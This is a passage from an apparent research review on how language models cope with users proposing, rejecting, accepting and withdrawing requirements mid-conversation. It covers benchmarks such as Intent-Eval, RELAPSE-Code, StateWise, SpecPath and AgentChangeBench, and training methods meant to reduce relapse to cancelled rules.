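The user then gives the weight and the price, and only the model's last reply is scored. The model answers every message, so it may have worked with two bags before the user rejects them.

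There are also four single-turn controls. One states the original problem, and another states it with two bags from the start. The other two state it with four bags and then add the proposal, which the user accepts in one and rejects in the other. Each model is therefore tested on eight versions of every task, or 3,312 in total.

### What a decision costs

| | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
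| Original task | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Original task with clarification | – | 51.00% |
| Revised task, stated directly | 90.85% | – |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.21% | 47.37% |

*Average accuracy of eight models.*

Splitting the task lowers accuracy the most, by 36.30 points. Two clarifying questions lower it by another 4.43 points, even though they don't change the task. Compared with the conversation without an event, accuracy is 5.55 points lower after an accepted change and 8.06 points lower after a rejected one. Clarification also adds two messages, and compared with that version, accuracy is only 1.12 and 3.63 points lower. Much of the drop after a proposed change may therefore come from interrupting the task at all.

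The single-turn controls give better evidence that the user's decision itself lowers accuracy, because the model receives everything in one message and has no earlier replies to mislead it. The revised tasks aren't harder than the originals, since models score about the same on both when the message states them directly. When the message states the old value, proposes the new one and accepts it, accuracy is 5.74 points lower than when the message states the new value directly. When the message rejects the proposal, accuracy is 7.52 points lower than with the original message.

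The wording may account for some of this loss. In the single-message version of the onion problem, the user introduces a "last minute thought", states as fact that the chef bought two bags, and adds, "Okay, let's do that." The message reads as if two people were speaking. A real user would probably make it clearer that the two bags were only an idea.

The averages also hide large differences between models.

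| Model | No event | Clarification | Accepted change | Rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| 3.7-Flash (presumably Google's Gemini) | 62.3 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.4 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 56.8 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 30.2 |
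| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 31.9 | 25.8 | 23.9 |

*Percentage correct over several turns, calculated for all 414 tasks from the scores for each kind of task.*

A rejected proposal lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 19 points, but lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.7-Flash by only two or three. It wasn't the most damaging event for those three models. The single-turn results are similarly uneven. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, account for about two-thirds of the total loss from rejected proposals, and the other six models lose 3.5 points on average.

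The drop in scores from clarification is also concentrated, with more than half of it coming from three models on programming tasks. On these tasks, 3.7-Flash fell from 99% to 68%, Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 58% and Gemma from 76% to 54%. The clarifying questions are about the function's name. Such large drops are odd, because when the user proposed a new name and rejected it, 3.7-Flash still scored 94% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 81%. Chen and colleagues offer no explanation.

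### Rejected and replaced values in wrong answers

In one maths problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposes paying Jairus $0.90 and then drops the idea. GPT-5.6-Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, but the correct answer was $6. In another problem, Greta puts half of a $2,400 paycheck into retirement savings and spends 20% on a car payment. The user proposes raising the 20% to 21% and then confirms the change, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and reported $720 left over instead of $696.

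Chen and colleagues use the term "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion for cases where a model treats something as a requirement because it was mentioned in the conversation. To measure how common this is, they looked at new errors, which are tasks that a model got right without an event but wrong after a decision. They added two more small Qwen models, for ten in all. After a rejection, 446 of 748 new errors (59.63%) contained the rejected content. After an acceptance, 201 of 649 (30.97%) contained the content that the accepted change had replaced. The shares were higher in maths, at 67.70% after a rejection and 47.94% after an acceptance, possibly because one changed number affects every later step of a calculation.

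These shares don't show how often the confusion caused the error. The automatic check searches the whole reply, including explanations and code comments, so it also counts a reply that mentions the two bags only to dismiss them. It would help to know how often correct replies contain the same content.

Some of the new errors would also have occurred without a proposal, because results vary from one conversation to the next. The ten models' scores imply that in 345 cases a model failed the task without an event but solved it after a rejected proposal. That is nearly half the number of new errors. When the change was accepted, models went from wrong to right in 442 cases and from right to wrong in 649.

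### Several proposals in a row

A user might consider several alternatives and reject them all. The team tested this case on 372 tasks by adding up to four proposals, each of which suggested a different value for the same requirement and was then rejected. For comparison, they added the same number of clarifying messages.

| Events added | Clarifications | Rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.58% | 47.58% |
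| 1 | 43.95% | 32.19% |
| 2 | 41.53% | 27.08% |
| 3 | 40.12% | 25.87% |
| 4 | 39.45% | 26.81% |

*Average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 26B.*

Four clarifications lowered accuracy by 8.13 points and four rejections by 20.77. The conversations had the same number of user messages, so length alone can't explain the difference. The first rejection lowered accuracy by 15 points, and the next three together lowered it by about five more. These four models are more easily confused by rejected proposals than the newest models are. The team reports the same general pattern for the other six, though it varies between models and tasks.

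Accuracy didn't recover when the user moved on to other questions either. When the user accepted or rejected a proposed change and then asked for clarification four times, accuracy fell by a further 2.72 points after a rejection and 3.50 after an acceptance.

In the published examples, the user rejects a proposal with a phrase such as "Ignore that revision", so the model has to find the old value earlier in the conversation. A rejection that restates the value, such as "No, keep four bags", would put the right number in the newest message. Users could easily do this, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it helps.

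### Why database and tool-call scores fall so far

The largest loss in Intent-Eval has nothing to do with proposals, because it appears in conversations that contain none.

| Model | Maths | Code | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| 3.7-Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98 → 74 | 95 → 81 | 93 → 43 | 96 → 49 |
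| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97 → 70 | 92 → 76 | 93 → 42 | 98 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 → 64 | 73 → 41 | 86 → 38 | 97 → 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 → 34 | 45 → 25 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

*Percentage correct in one message, then over several turns without an event.*

The stronger models solve about 95% of the database and tool-call tasks in one message and about 40% over several turns. Five of these models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks over several turns, although they come from five model families and differ widely on maths and code. On tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model overall, scored highest over several turns. Both results would be surprising if the scores mainly reflected how well models follow a conversation.

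For tool calls, the scoring rule probably explains part of the loss. Laban and colleagues took all these tasks from a set that requires several calls in one answer. One task asks for the areas of three triangular gardens. Suppose the user gives the measurements one garden at a time, and the model makes each call as soon as it has the measurements. It makes all three calls but fails because its last reply contains only the third.

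*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that models do behave this way on these tasks and considers this a reasonable assumption for them to make. Its researchers therefore added an instruction to output every call needed for the complete request at each turn. They also added a line to the maths instructions about how to mark the answer. Intent-Eval's maths instructions don't contain that line, so Chen and colleagues may have kept the original tool-call instructions too.

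The added instruction doesn't prevent every failure. On 20 tool-call tasks chosen because GPT-5.2 often failed them, GPT-5 scored 85% when it wrote the last reply, but three other models scored between 35% and 60%. The scoring problem also affects the original split tasks. Laban and colleagues counted a model's best attempt instead of its last, but that attempt still had to contain every call, so the tool-call losses they report may be too large.

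The database tasks are harder to explain. A model's query has to return the same results as the reference query, so it must match exactly what the user wants. *Agentic Context Management* tested GPT-5.4-mini on all 107 split database tasks, after adding instructions on how to mark the final query.

| What GPT-5.4-mini received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The original question in one message | 94.4% |
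| The conversation | 56.1% |
| The user's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| The conversation without the model's replies | 69.2% |
| A request rebuilt from the user's messages, with the earlier work that passed a check | 75.7% |

Joining the user's messages recovers only 7.5 of the 38 points lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how the simulated user words the request rather than from the back-and-forth. The researchers found that the simulated user sometimes changes the meaning of a detail or leaves out something important. Such omissions seem rare in the database tasks, though. GPT-5 checked the 25 hardest ones and judged that the user's messages always contained enough information. The messages may be complete but less clear than the original question.

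Chen and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, to play the user, and inspected 500 of its conversations by hand. Of 2,317 messages meant to convey part of a task, 2,284 did so properly. The other 33 could have affected at most 7% of the conversations, far too few to explain a drop of 50 points. The limits on reply length don't explain it either, since they were higher in conversation (4,096 tokens per reply) than in the single-turn tests (1,000 tokens).

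The way the test is built probably lowers the tool-call scores, and the wording of the split requests may lower the database scores. Neither problem explains the differences between the four conversations, which use the same pieces and the same scoring. Both may hide part of the effect, because a rejected proposal can't lower the score on a task the model would have failed anyway. Maths is less affected by these problems, and average accuracy there fell from 64.1% without an event to 62.0% with clarification, 57.3% after an accepted change and 53.0% after a rejected one.

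On code, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored at least 85% in all four conversations, which Chen and colleagues think may reflect recent progress in coding assistants. The code tasks also suit the scoring better, because a model usually writes out the whole function in its last reply and the proposed change affects only the function's name. Even so, some models had trouble with a new name. 3.7-Flash's score fell from 99% to 44% after the user accepted one. Qwen3-8B scored 75% when a single message gave the new name directly, but 42% when the message proposed the name and accepted it.

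### Training on the requirements that still apply

Chen and colleagues also developed a training method, Intent-OPSD (short for on-policy self-distillation). As in *Found in Conversation*, a model learns from a copy of itself that receives the whole task in one message, but here that message depends on the user's decision. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers keep only the training tasks that the model can solve in one message, both in the original form and with the change. Its failures in conversation are then unlikely to come from the difficulty of the task.
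2. They make two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training updates the other.
3. The copy in training goes through the whole conversation, including any proposal and decision, and writes a final answer.
4. The frozen copy receives one message with the task as it now stands. If the user rejected two bags, the message says four, and if the user accepted them, it says two.
5. At each point in the answer, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the first copy's probabilities closer to those of the frozen one.

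If the answer has n tokens, the quantity that training reduces is:

loss = (1/n) × the sum, over all n tokens, of JS(probabilities from the conversation, probabilities from the clean task)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The four kinds of conversation count equally, and the earlier replies are not trained directly. After training, the model uses only the conversation.

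Zheng and colleagues use a similar comparison in MAIGO, but their reference keeps everything the user has said. In the onion problem, it would still contain the rejected two bags, which Intent-OPSD's frozen copy never receives.

The team trained four models separately on each kind of task. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the frozen copy's correct answers to the clean task.

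| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 46.10% | 55.57% | 59.42% |
| Clarification | 42.71% | 51.83% | 55.55% |
| Accepted change | 40.96% | 43.03% | 50.93% |
| Rejected change | 31.46% | 39.13% | 38.57% |
| Average | 40.31% | 47.39% | 51.12% |

*Average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 26B.*

Training with Intent-OPSD raised average accuracy by 10.81 points, and all 16 combinations of model and task improved overall. It helped least with rejected changes, where ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. Before training, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by about 15 points compared with a conversation without an event, and after training it lowered accuracy by 21. Four rejections lowered the trained models' accuracy by 25 points, compared with 21 before training. The models handled conversations better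 in general, but the training did not improve their ability to disregard a proposal that the user had rejected.

Accuracy after a rejection fell in four of the 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B had the biggest drop, from 37.86% to 23.30% on maths, although its accuracy after an accepted change rose from 54.37% to 64.08%. This would be expected if the model had learned to adopt the newest number whatever the user decided, but the scores alone can't confirm that. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after a rejection fell from 38.46% to 31.73% on tool calls and by two points on code, and Gemma's also fell by two points on code.

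About half of the average gain comes from tool calls, which improved by 21.46 points, while code improved by about two. Gemma's tool-call score rose from 40.38% to 82.69% in conversations without a proposal, so this gain can't come from distinguishing accepted changes from rejected ones. The frozen copy receives the complete request and therefore favours an answer that contains every call. Training may simply have taught Gemma to repeat its earlier calls in the last reply. The higher score also means the conversations contained enough information to solve most of these tasks.

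Intent-Eval covers decisions about only one requirement at a time. Applying the training method to real conversations would be harder, because the frozen copy must be given a correct statement of what the user currently wants. The researchers have this for Intent-Eval because they wrote both versions of every task and know which one applies. In a real conversation, someone would first have to work out what the user wants from their messages. Chen and colleagues suggest extracting the requirements automatically and having people review the unclear cases.

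## Rules the user has withdrawn

Unlike the rejected proposals that Chen and colleagues tested in Intent-Eval, a withdrawn rule applied for a while, and the model may already have followed it. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to define an extra function called audit_log in every solution. The assistant does so for a few tasks, then the user withdraws the requirement. Several turns later, the assistant is still defining audit_log, sometimes next to a comment saying the function has been removed.

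This is the simplest form of relapse. Zhu built a test called RELAPSE-Code to measure how often relapses happen and a system called ReBIND to prevent them.

### Counting relapses in code

RELAPSE-Code uses 67 short Python problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. In each conversation, a scripted user states the problem and then asks for two, five or eight helper functions, one per message. The functions can be empty, so they don't affect whether the solution works. The user then cancels the second function by name, and the model writes a single program.

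In some scripts the user cancels a request right after making the requests. In others the user first asks for something unrelated, such as a note on the program's running time. In one published script, the user says to stop defining the cancelled function and to keep the code lean, so a program that still defines it breaks an explicit instruction. If a user only dropped a rule, they might not mind an answer that still followed it.

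A small program checks the model's code for each rule. It looks for a definition of the function, so a comment that mentions the function doesn't count as a relapse. Zhu compared the checker's results with a human annotator's judgements of 182 programs, and the annotator initially disagreed in four cases. In all four, the annotator had missed a definition accompanied by a comment claiming that it was gone.

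ReBIND keeps a ledger that records each rule's wording, checking program and history. When the user withdraws a rule, ReBIND keeps its entry but marks it as cancelled. Zhu calls such an entry a tombstone. Tombstones are useful because a checker given only the active rules would not look for a function that the user no longer wants.

Unlike the audit_log story, the test uses scripts that contain no replies from the model, which writes code only once, after the cancellation. Zhu relies on the fact that the model nearly always defines such functions while the rule is active. RELAPSE-Code therefore measures whether a model acts on a cancelled request in its input, but not whether it can drop a habit from its own earlier answers.

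### More rules, more relapses

Zhu's main results come from Qwen3-8B.

| Helper functions requested | Relapse, cancelled immediately | Relapse, cancelled after other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

*Share of programs that define the cancelled function.*

Qwen3-8B almost never went back to a cancelled rule when there were two functions, but it did so in up to 40% of programs when there were eight. The number of rules may not be the only reason, because all the requests have the same wording. After one of eight is cancelled, the model has to define the other seven and skip the second name in a long run of similar ones. Eight rules about different things might be easier to keep apart, but Zhu didn't test this.

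Zhu also added up to eight turns of unrelated messages after the cancellation. Relapse was already 0.233 when the model answered immediately, and it didn't change detectably with more turns. This differs from the speaking styles that Lin and colleagues tested, which models followed well at first and less well later.

The stronger models never relapsed, across 600 programs for Qwen3-Max, a larger model from the same family, and 594 for Kimi K2.7-Code. Their true relapse rates on this test are therefore probably below about 0.5%. The test is too easy for these models to show whether they would relapse in harder cases.

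### Sending only the active rules

ReBIND's repair replaces the whole conversation with one new message. In the published script, the user asks for five helper functions and then cancels one of them, sanitize_args. ReBIND compiles the ledger into a specification, a numbered list that contains the task, the ban on outside libraries and the four functions still required, with no mention of sanitize_args.

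With this specification, Qwen3-8B produced no relapses in 2,968 programs. This is unsurprising, since a model that never receives a function's name is unlikely to produce it. Keeping the record of the rules correct is harder. Zhu's scripts name each cancelled function, but a real user might write "actually, forget the logging stuff". When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama-3.1-8B to keep track of the rules itself, its lists were almost never completely correct.

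The repair also used 1.49 times as many tokens per finished task, and between 6.7% and 10.6% of the replies contained code that the checker could not read. Zhu leaves those replies out of the relapse rate. In the experiment on short notes described below, the specification would still have a lower relapse rate than the unaltered conversation if every unreadable program were counted as a relapse.

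Most of the gain came from recording that the rule had been cancelled and checking whether the model still followed it, which can be done without replacing the conversation. Zhu let the model retry after a failed check, with the same limit on tokens and attempts in each condition. Relapse was 0.250 when the checker had no record of the cancellation, 0.025 when the checker could report the unwanted function to the model, and zero with the compiled specification.

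A single sentence added to the conversation also helped, though less.

| What Qwen3-8B received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.135 |
| The conversation and an unrelated reminder about document numbers | 0.140 |
| The conversation and a reminder that the user had revoked the requirement | 0.087 |
| The conversation and a reminder that the function was no longer needed, with an instruction to define no unrequested helpers | 0.047 |
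| The compiled specification instead of the conversation | 0.000 |

The unrelated reminder made no clear difference, so adding just any sentence isn't enough. The simple withdrawal note removed about a third of the relapses, though this result is borderline under one of Zhu's stricter statistical tests. The longer note removed about two-thirds, but besides repeating the withdrawal, it added a new rule against extra helper functions.

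ReBIND can estimate the risk of a relapse in advance by comparing programs sampled with a rule's text in place to programs sampled with neutral text of the same length instead. When one conversation later led to a relapse and another didn't, the estimate was higher for the first about 90% of the time. But this sampling uses about 15 times as many tokens as solving the task, so checking the finished program takes far less compute.

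### Scoring persistence and relapse separately

RELAPSE-Code cancels one rule and scores one program. In StateWise, Varshney and Yadav test models on formatting rules over conversations of four to eight turns. Their scripts add, amend and withdraw rules, and half of the conversations include an unrelated request before returning to the task. The model writes every reply itself, so answers that followed an old rule remain in the history.

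Besides persistence, they calculate a relapse score for each answer: the share of withdrawn or replaced rules that it still satisfies.

Suppose a shop owner wants product descriptions.

| Turn | User's request | Active rules | Old rules | Model's answer | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe a lamp in three bullet points and end with "Ask us anything" | Three bullets; closing phrase | None | Follows both rules | 2/2 | – |
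| 2 | Use five bullet points instead | Five bullets; closing phrase | Three bullets | Follows both active rules | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| 3 | Drop the closing phrase and avoid commas | Five bullets; no commas | Three bullets; closing phrase | Five bullets, with commas and the closing phrase | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | Describe a chair in the same way | Five bullets; no commas | Three bullets; closing phrase | Five bullets without commas, but with the closing phrase | 2/2 | 1/2 |

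Persistence averages 0.875 over the four turns, and relapse averages 0.33 over the three turns that have old rules. At turn 4 the model satisfies every active rule but also adds a phrase the owner no longer wants. This conversation fails because success requires every answer to satisfy all the active rules and none of the old ones that count towards relapse.

The relapse score can be too strict. If the owner allows commas again, a description without any is still acceptable, but it counts as a relapse. Varshney and Yadav found that relapses were concentrated in rules of this kind, such as bans on commas or digits, and in rules about the number of sentences or paragraphs, so some of the answers counted as relapses might not bother a real user.

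### Stating the rules correctly and still breaking them

Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages:

1. The model learned to list the active and cancelled rules in a conversation, and to write answers when given a correct list.
2. It went through new conversations, writing a list and then an answer at each turn. Training used only the turns where the list was exactly right and the answer satisfied every active rule without relapsing.
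3. It learned from 931 pairs of its own answers. In most pairs, one answer followed a cancelled rule and the other did not, and training made the second kind more likely. This is preference training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Relapse | Persistence | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.130 | 0.799 | 29.0% |
| After the first two stages | 0.246 | 0.853 | 32.7% |
| After preference training | 0.094 | 0.834 | 37.0% |

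*Results on 300 test conversations, which include six kinds of rule that were not in the training data.*

The first two stages made the model better at following active rules but nearly doubled its relapses. It seems to have relapsed despite keeping track of the rules. In a separate set of conversations with only familiar kinds of rule, relapse rose from 0.110 to 0.258 even though the model's lists were exactly right on 92% of turns. Preference training then cut relapse to 0.042, while the lists became slightly less accurate, at 89%, so the model had learned to act on its lists. When conversations also included unfamiliar rules, only about half of the lists were exactly right.

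Varshney and Yadav attribute the rise to the second stage removing relapses from the training examples, so the model sees only good answers and gets no signal against bad ones. Learning to obey rules also seems to make old rules harder to drop. Training on single messages, with no withdrawals, raised relapse from 0.130 to 0.164. When the preference pairs contrasted only broken and satisfied active rules, relapse rose further, from 0.246 to 0.284. Swapping the labels on half of the original pairs left relapse at 0.242, so the extra training alone had almost no effect.

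In a second training run with Llama, relapse similarly rose from 0.124 to 0.263 and then fell to 0.097. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, relapse was 0.230 before training and 0.220 after the first two stages, so learning to track rules doesn't always cause more relapses. Preference training then lowered it to 0.144.

The same training made Llama worse at following other instructions. Its score fell from 72.5% to 66.0% on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions in single messages, and from 40.0% to 33.6% on the third turn of Multi-IF, where rules accumulate but never change. Averaging the weights of the trained and untrained models raised the scores to 70.6% and 40.7%, but relapse also rose, to 0.152. Mixing ordinary instructions into the training might avoid this trade-off, but the team didn't try it.

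Models can also break active rules that they remember. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models developed ideas over several turns and then restated their constraints with 97.3% accuracy, but more than one model had broken rules that it could still recall.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), an experiment on the inner workings of eight models in conversations about searches and bookings, suggests how an old instruction can keep its influence. In these models, later text can't change the internal representation of earlier text, so when a user replaces one value with another, such as a new area for a restaurant search, the old value remains where the user first mentioned it. Simple classifiers could tell from the models' internal activity which value each mention contained, with 87–90% accuracy for the old value and 89–94% for the new one, compared with 50% for guessing.

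Dokme and Heck then blocked the models from using the earlier mention of a value. This reduced the models' preference for that value by an average of 14.7 units on a logarithmic scale when the value still applied, and by 6.3 units when the user had replaced it. The update had weakened the old mention's influence without removing it.

They also looked at search conditions that models had wrongly omitted. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 197 of 687 omissions occurred even though the model seemed to represent the condition as applicable and didn't favour a wrong value. These experiments concern replaced values and missing conditions, not withdrawn rules, but they show that a model can contain the correct information without that information determining what it does.

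### Reminders that name the withdrawn rule

Varshney and Yadav also tried reminders on the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, putting a correct list of the rules before every user message. When the list contained only active rules, relapse was 0.148, close to the 0.130 without a list. When it also contained the cancelled rules under a "do not follow" header, relapse rose to 0.380. This seems to contradict Zhu's result, in which a note naming the cancelled function reduced relapse from 0.135 to 0.087.

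The reminders differ in almost every respect.

| | Zhu's note | Varshney and Yadav's header |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rules | Define an empty function | Formatting, such as avoiding commas |
| Cancelled rules named | One | All so far |
| Wording | A sentence saying that the user has revoked the requirement | A list under a "do not follow" header |
| Frequency | Once | Before every user message |
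| Model's earlier answers in the history | None | All |

Varshney and Yadav suggest that any prominent mention of a cancelled rule, even a negative one, prompts a small model to follow it. Zhu's note is a counterexample, because it mentions the function and still helps. Varshney and Yadav's own training results don't fit such a general claim either. After the first stage, a model that listed the cancelled rules relapsed about as often (0.254) as one trained to list only the active rules (0.276).

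The wording of the header may be part of the problem. Zhu's sentence puts the requirement and its cancellation together, but a list item looks like an ordinary instruction if the model overlooks the heading. "Do not follow: use no commas" is also a double negative. The earlier answers, which followed the old rules, may also have made the model more likely to keep following the rules listed under the header.

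Experiments on forbidden words give some support to the idea that naming a forbidden thing can prompt a model to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions not to use a particular word. The instruction had made the word more likely in 27.2% of the failures, compared with 12.8% of the successes, so this effect can't explain most of the failures. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and more so when long or related text followed. Repetition helped models suppress the concept, so it is less likely that the header failed just because it was repeated, although avoiding a word is a simpler task than dropping a formatting rule.

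Until both reminders are tested on the same model and conversations, it is safer to tell the model what now applies than to list what doesn't. But even a correct list of current rules may not be enough while the old conversation is still there. Varshney and Yadav's list of active rules left the history in place and didn't reduce relapse, whereas Zhu's specification replaced the history and eliminated relapse. Similarly, Zhang, Cao and colleagues saw partial recovery when they supplied the true final request but kept the conversation.

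### Cancelled requirements in current coding agents

Leaving out an empty function is much easier than changing a real software project. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took five tasks from changes developers had made to open-source projects. For each task, they wrote several message histories that end with the same requirements, so the same tests can score every version. They ran seven models, including GPT-5.4-Mini, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.7-Code, in each of two agent programs.

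| How the user gives the requirements | Average success | Failures among 100 runs that succeeded with one statement |
|---|---|---|
| States them once | 78.8% | – |
| States them twice | 75.8% | 19 |
| Splits them across messages | 77.7% | 11 |
| Asks for an old behaviour, then replaces it | 81.1% | 8 |
| Adds a temporary requirement, then cancels it | 80.3% | 13 |

Cancellation didn't lower the average. With only five tasks, a difference of one or two points in either direction means little.

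The last column matches runs with the same task, model, agent program and repeat number. Of the 100 runs that succeeded when the user stated the requirements once, 35 had a counterpart that failed with at least one of the other histories. Agents don't produce the same result every time, so some of the 35 would also have failed on a second attempt at the original request. Stating the same requirements twice was followed by more failures than cancelling one. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the failures to cancellation itself.

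At least one failure does look like a relapse, though the user had replaced the earlier instruction rather than just withdrawn it. The task involved how a program called Tracecat retrieves secrets, such as passwords. The user first asked for the old behaviour, then said instead that a missing required secret must cause an error. The agent kept the old behaviour and failed the test for this case.

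SpecPath's tests check only the final requirements, so they might miss a less harmful relapse, such as an agent adding an unwanted but harmless audit_log function. The agents also begin work only after receiving all the messages, so they never have to remove code they wrote for a cancelled requirement. About a fifth of the 1,470 runs produced no usable result, mostly because of missing records or problems at the model providers. Wu and colleagues propose that agents keep a ledger of active and cancelled requirements before they edit code, but they haven't tested this.

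Current models do much worse when a conversation contains many changes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested eight recent models on their 125 tasks. They chose withdrawn requirements that would make the answer wrong if the model still followed them. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when it received the final request directly, but only 18.4% in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%.

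Those conversations also contain replaced requirements, and the scores don't separate the two kinds of change. In some of the records, which the team read, agents often correctly left out withdrawn goals. A common mistake in tool calls was putting a replacement value in the wrong place. Replacements may therefore account for more of the loss than withdrawals.

Missing a withdrawal also seems to hurt web-browsing agents less than missing other changes. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, partway through a task. They compared agents that received the user's change with agents that did not, scoring both against the final request. The gap in scores was smaller for withdrawals than for additions or revisions, even though the researchers designed every change to alter the correct answer. Receiving a withdrawal mainly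 helped the agent finish sooner.

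## How quickly agents respond to a new goal or an update during work

Two agents can reach the same result after a change of plan but take different amounts of time to respond. One might start on the new request in its next message, while the other first finishes a list the customer no longer needs. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay in simulated customer service conversations where the customer moves from one goal to another.

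### Three recovery times

AgentChangeBench contains 50 banking tasks, 100 airline tasks and 165 retail tasks, and runs on tau2-bench's software. Each task has a fixed list of goals, such as proving one's identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. The agent never receives this list. A language model plays the customer as one of five characters, including an impatient business customer and a nervous beginner. The customer moves to the next goal after four messages about the current one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

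Afterwards, a judge model reads the conversation and marks when the goal changed and when the agent first acknowledged the new goal, called a relevant tool and achieved the goal. For each of the three events:

recovery time = turn of the event − turn in which the customer changes the goal

Rana and colleagues count each message, whether from the customer or the agent, as one turn. Suppose a bank customer is reviewing recent transactions and decides at turn 10 to dispute one.

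| Turn | What happens | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The customer asks to dispute a charge | – |
| 12 | The agent acknowledges the request | Acknowledgment: 2 |
| 13 | The agent calls the tool for filing disputes | First relevant tool call: 3 |
| 15 | The bank has the dispute on file | Completion: 5 |

Recovery time is infinite when the event it measures never happens, so a finite average has to leave those cases out. An agent that completes only the easy requests can therefore look fast.

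### What counts as a recovery

Rana and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest, but their main comparison uses the recovery rate, the share of goal changes that an agent recovers from. An agent counts as recovering if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it doesn't call the right tool or achieve the goal.

| Model and service | Recovered | Transferred to a human | Task score | Redundant tool calls |
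|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 92.2% | 7.8% | 59.5 | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, airline | 79.2% | 19.8% | 69.9 | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, airline | 48.6% | – | 40.7 | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o, retail | 88.0% | 12.0% | 50.7 | 89.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, retail | 91.8% | 6.7% | 61.6 | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retail | 53.5% | 45.1% | 51.3 | 66.4% |

*Results on the tasks that the team added to those from tau2-bench. The task score, out of 100, gives partial credit for correct actions (45%), following the rules of the service (30%) and passing on the right information (25%).*

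These models are now outdated. On the airline tasks, Claude had a lower recovery rate than GPT-4o but a task score ten points higher. Transfers explain most of this. Of Claude's 101 airline goal changes, 80 counted as recovered and 20 ended in a transfer, so it could have missed at most one. All of GPT-4o's unrecovered changes were transfers too. The recovery rate mostly reflects how often an agent transferred the customer, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the agent noticed the new goal.

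Handing a customer over can also be reasonable. In a published banking conversation, GPT-4o unlocked a customer's card but got an error when it tried to file a dispute. The customer then asked about wire transfer limits, which the agent had no tool to look up, so it handed the customer over. The same conversation also shows a problem with the scripted changes. The task lists the card and the dispute as two successive goals, but the customer asked for both in the opening message, so the agent knew about the second goal from the start.

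Gemini's 48.6% warrants particular caution because Rana and colleagues leave it out of their full results, where they say they lacked the credits to assess those runs. They blame late detection of the new goal, but on the older airline tasks Gemini recovered from only 32.1% of changes and transferred the customer in the other 67.9%, so late detection can't be the main reason there.

The retail agents made many redundant function calls. A call counts as redundant if it exactly repeats another within three turns, or if the agent has already called the same function twice in a batch. By this measure, 591 of GPT-4o's 663 calls on the new retail tasks were redundant, and about two-thirds of those were exact repeats. The others may include necessary work, such as looking up the third of a customer's orders. The published tables don't compare the same task with and without a change of goal, so the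 goal changes may not have caused the repetition.

### Updates that arrive before the model has finished reasoning

The customers in AgentChangeBench wait for a reply before they change the subject. Reasoning models can take minutes to produce one, and meanwhile the user may notice a mistake in the request. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested whether a model can use a correction that arrives partway through its reasoning. The experiment has four steps:

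1. The researchers change a maths or programming problem so that it has a different answer.
2. The model works through the changed problem, which shows how long its full reasoning is.
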